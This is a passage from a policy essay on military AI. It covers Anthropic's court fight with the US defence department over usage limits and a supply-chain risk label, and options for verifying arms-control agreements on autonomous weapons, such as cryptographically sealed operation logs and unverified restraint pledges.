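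In practice, "all lawful uses" lets the department decide whether to use lethal autonomous weapons, because American law does not ban them and the main rules about them are in a directive that the department can waive. That may be right in a democracy, as Thayer argues, since voters can't remove Amodei. But it also means that the same officials who are in a hurry decide what counts as reliable enough.

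According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI says its contracts with the department forbid using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". If the wording is as strict as it sounds, the department has accepted a limit from OpenAI much like the one it refused from Anthropic. That would fit Lin's conclusion that the department acted largely to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public.

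The courts have disagreed, partly because the department used two different laws. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic's speech, and struck down the label under the first law. She left the department free to choose its suppliers (National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the second law by two votes to one, and found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the majority made the law depend on what a company does, regardless of its reasons (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). If so, any contractor that restricts the use of its product for safety reasons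 could face the same label, and fewer contractors will set such restrictions.

The government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until it does, the exclusion stands. On 20 November Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that the company was still "definitely" a risk and that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction than the two limits in Lin's order.

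Neither ruling settles whether Claude can select targets reliably. That is the question that matters for the risk of war, and answering it requires test results that outsiders can examine.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Anthropic could not see whether its customer kept to the contract, and two rival states would have the same problem with a treaty on military AI. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let each side make up to 18 inspections a year until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, and adding more took time and left traces. But an army can change the software on thousands of drones at once, in minutes, after the inspectors have left.

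Inspecting the code also reveals secrets, which is why the NSCAI commissioners expected states to refuse inspections. An enemy that has read a swarm's software can look for a pattern that confuses the swarm. Testing whether two swarms are safe near each other requires the software of both, and each side would learn from the test how to beat the other.

As an alternative, the commissioners suggested that weapons produce records of their operation that outsiders can authenticate. If one state suspected another of breaking an agreement, inspectors could check a sample. The commissioners gave no design, but existing cryptography provides one. Each weapon would log who approved an attack and when. A mathematical function would turn each day's log into a short code, which the state would give to its rival. The rival could not work out the log's contents from the code, but changing even one entry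 would change the code. After a disputed incident, the state would open that day's log, and the rival could recompute the code to confirm that nobody had altered the log.

A small sample of records can be enough to detect violations. If 5% of a state's attacks lacked human approval, an inspector who drew 30 attack records at random would have a 79% chance of finding at least one such attack. With 60 records, the chance would be about 95%.

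The method shows only that nobody changed the log afterwards, not that the log was true when the weapon recorded it. A state could have a soldier press "approve" all day without looking, or keep a second set of drones that log nothing. Even reliable records come too late to stop a clash that lasts a few minutes, though they could later help a government decide whether the other side attacked on purpose.

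Rules are easier to check when they cover things a rival can see or count, such as how close drones fly, how many there are, or whether warheads are stored apart from their missiles. Such rules limit what faulty software can do, even though they don't regulate the software itself.

### What an unchecked promise is worth

The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons partly because they expected commitments from Russia and China to be "empty ones". A ban would then bind mainly the countries that obey the law, and could divide the United States from allies that joined the ban. They also noted that states had been discussing such weapons at the UN since 2014 without agreeing on how to define them.

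Their suspicion has a strong precedent. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty without inspections, and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Western governments learned its size mainly from scientists who defected, the first in 1989.

Yet the same commissioners wanted unverified promises not to let machines decide on nuclear launch, and thought these could calm a rival that automates only out of fear. This is more consistent than it looks, because a promise is more likely to hold when the country making it would gain little by breaking it. A state that cheats on a ban on drone swarms may win battles, but one that secretly gives a machine the power to start a nuclear war gains little and endangers itself.

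Restraint has worked without verification, even for important weapons. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and from bases abroad. Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar steps eight days later. The two countries removed thousands of warheads from service without a treaty or inspections, although American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised. Both governments already wanted fewer of these weapons, because the Soviet Union was falling apart and neither could be sure who would control the Soviet ones.

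Governments could also share designs that make accidents less likely. The commissioners recalled that in the 1970s the United States gave the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authority. These locks make a weapon safer without making it more effective, and the commissioners did not know whether military AI has an equivalent. A tripwire that counts shots might qualify, but a program that recognises targets more accurately would not, because it would also help the rival hit them.
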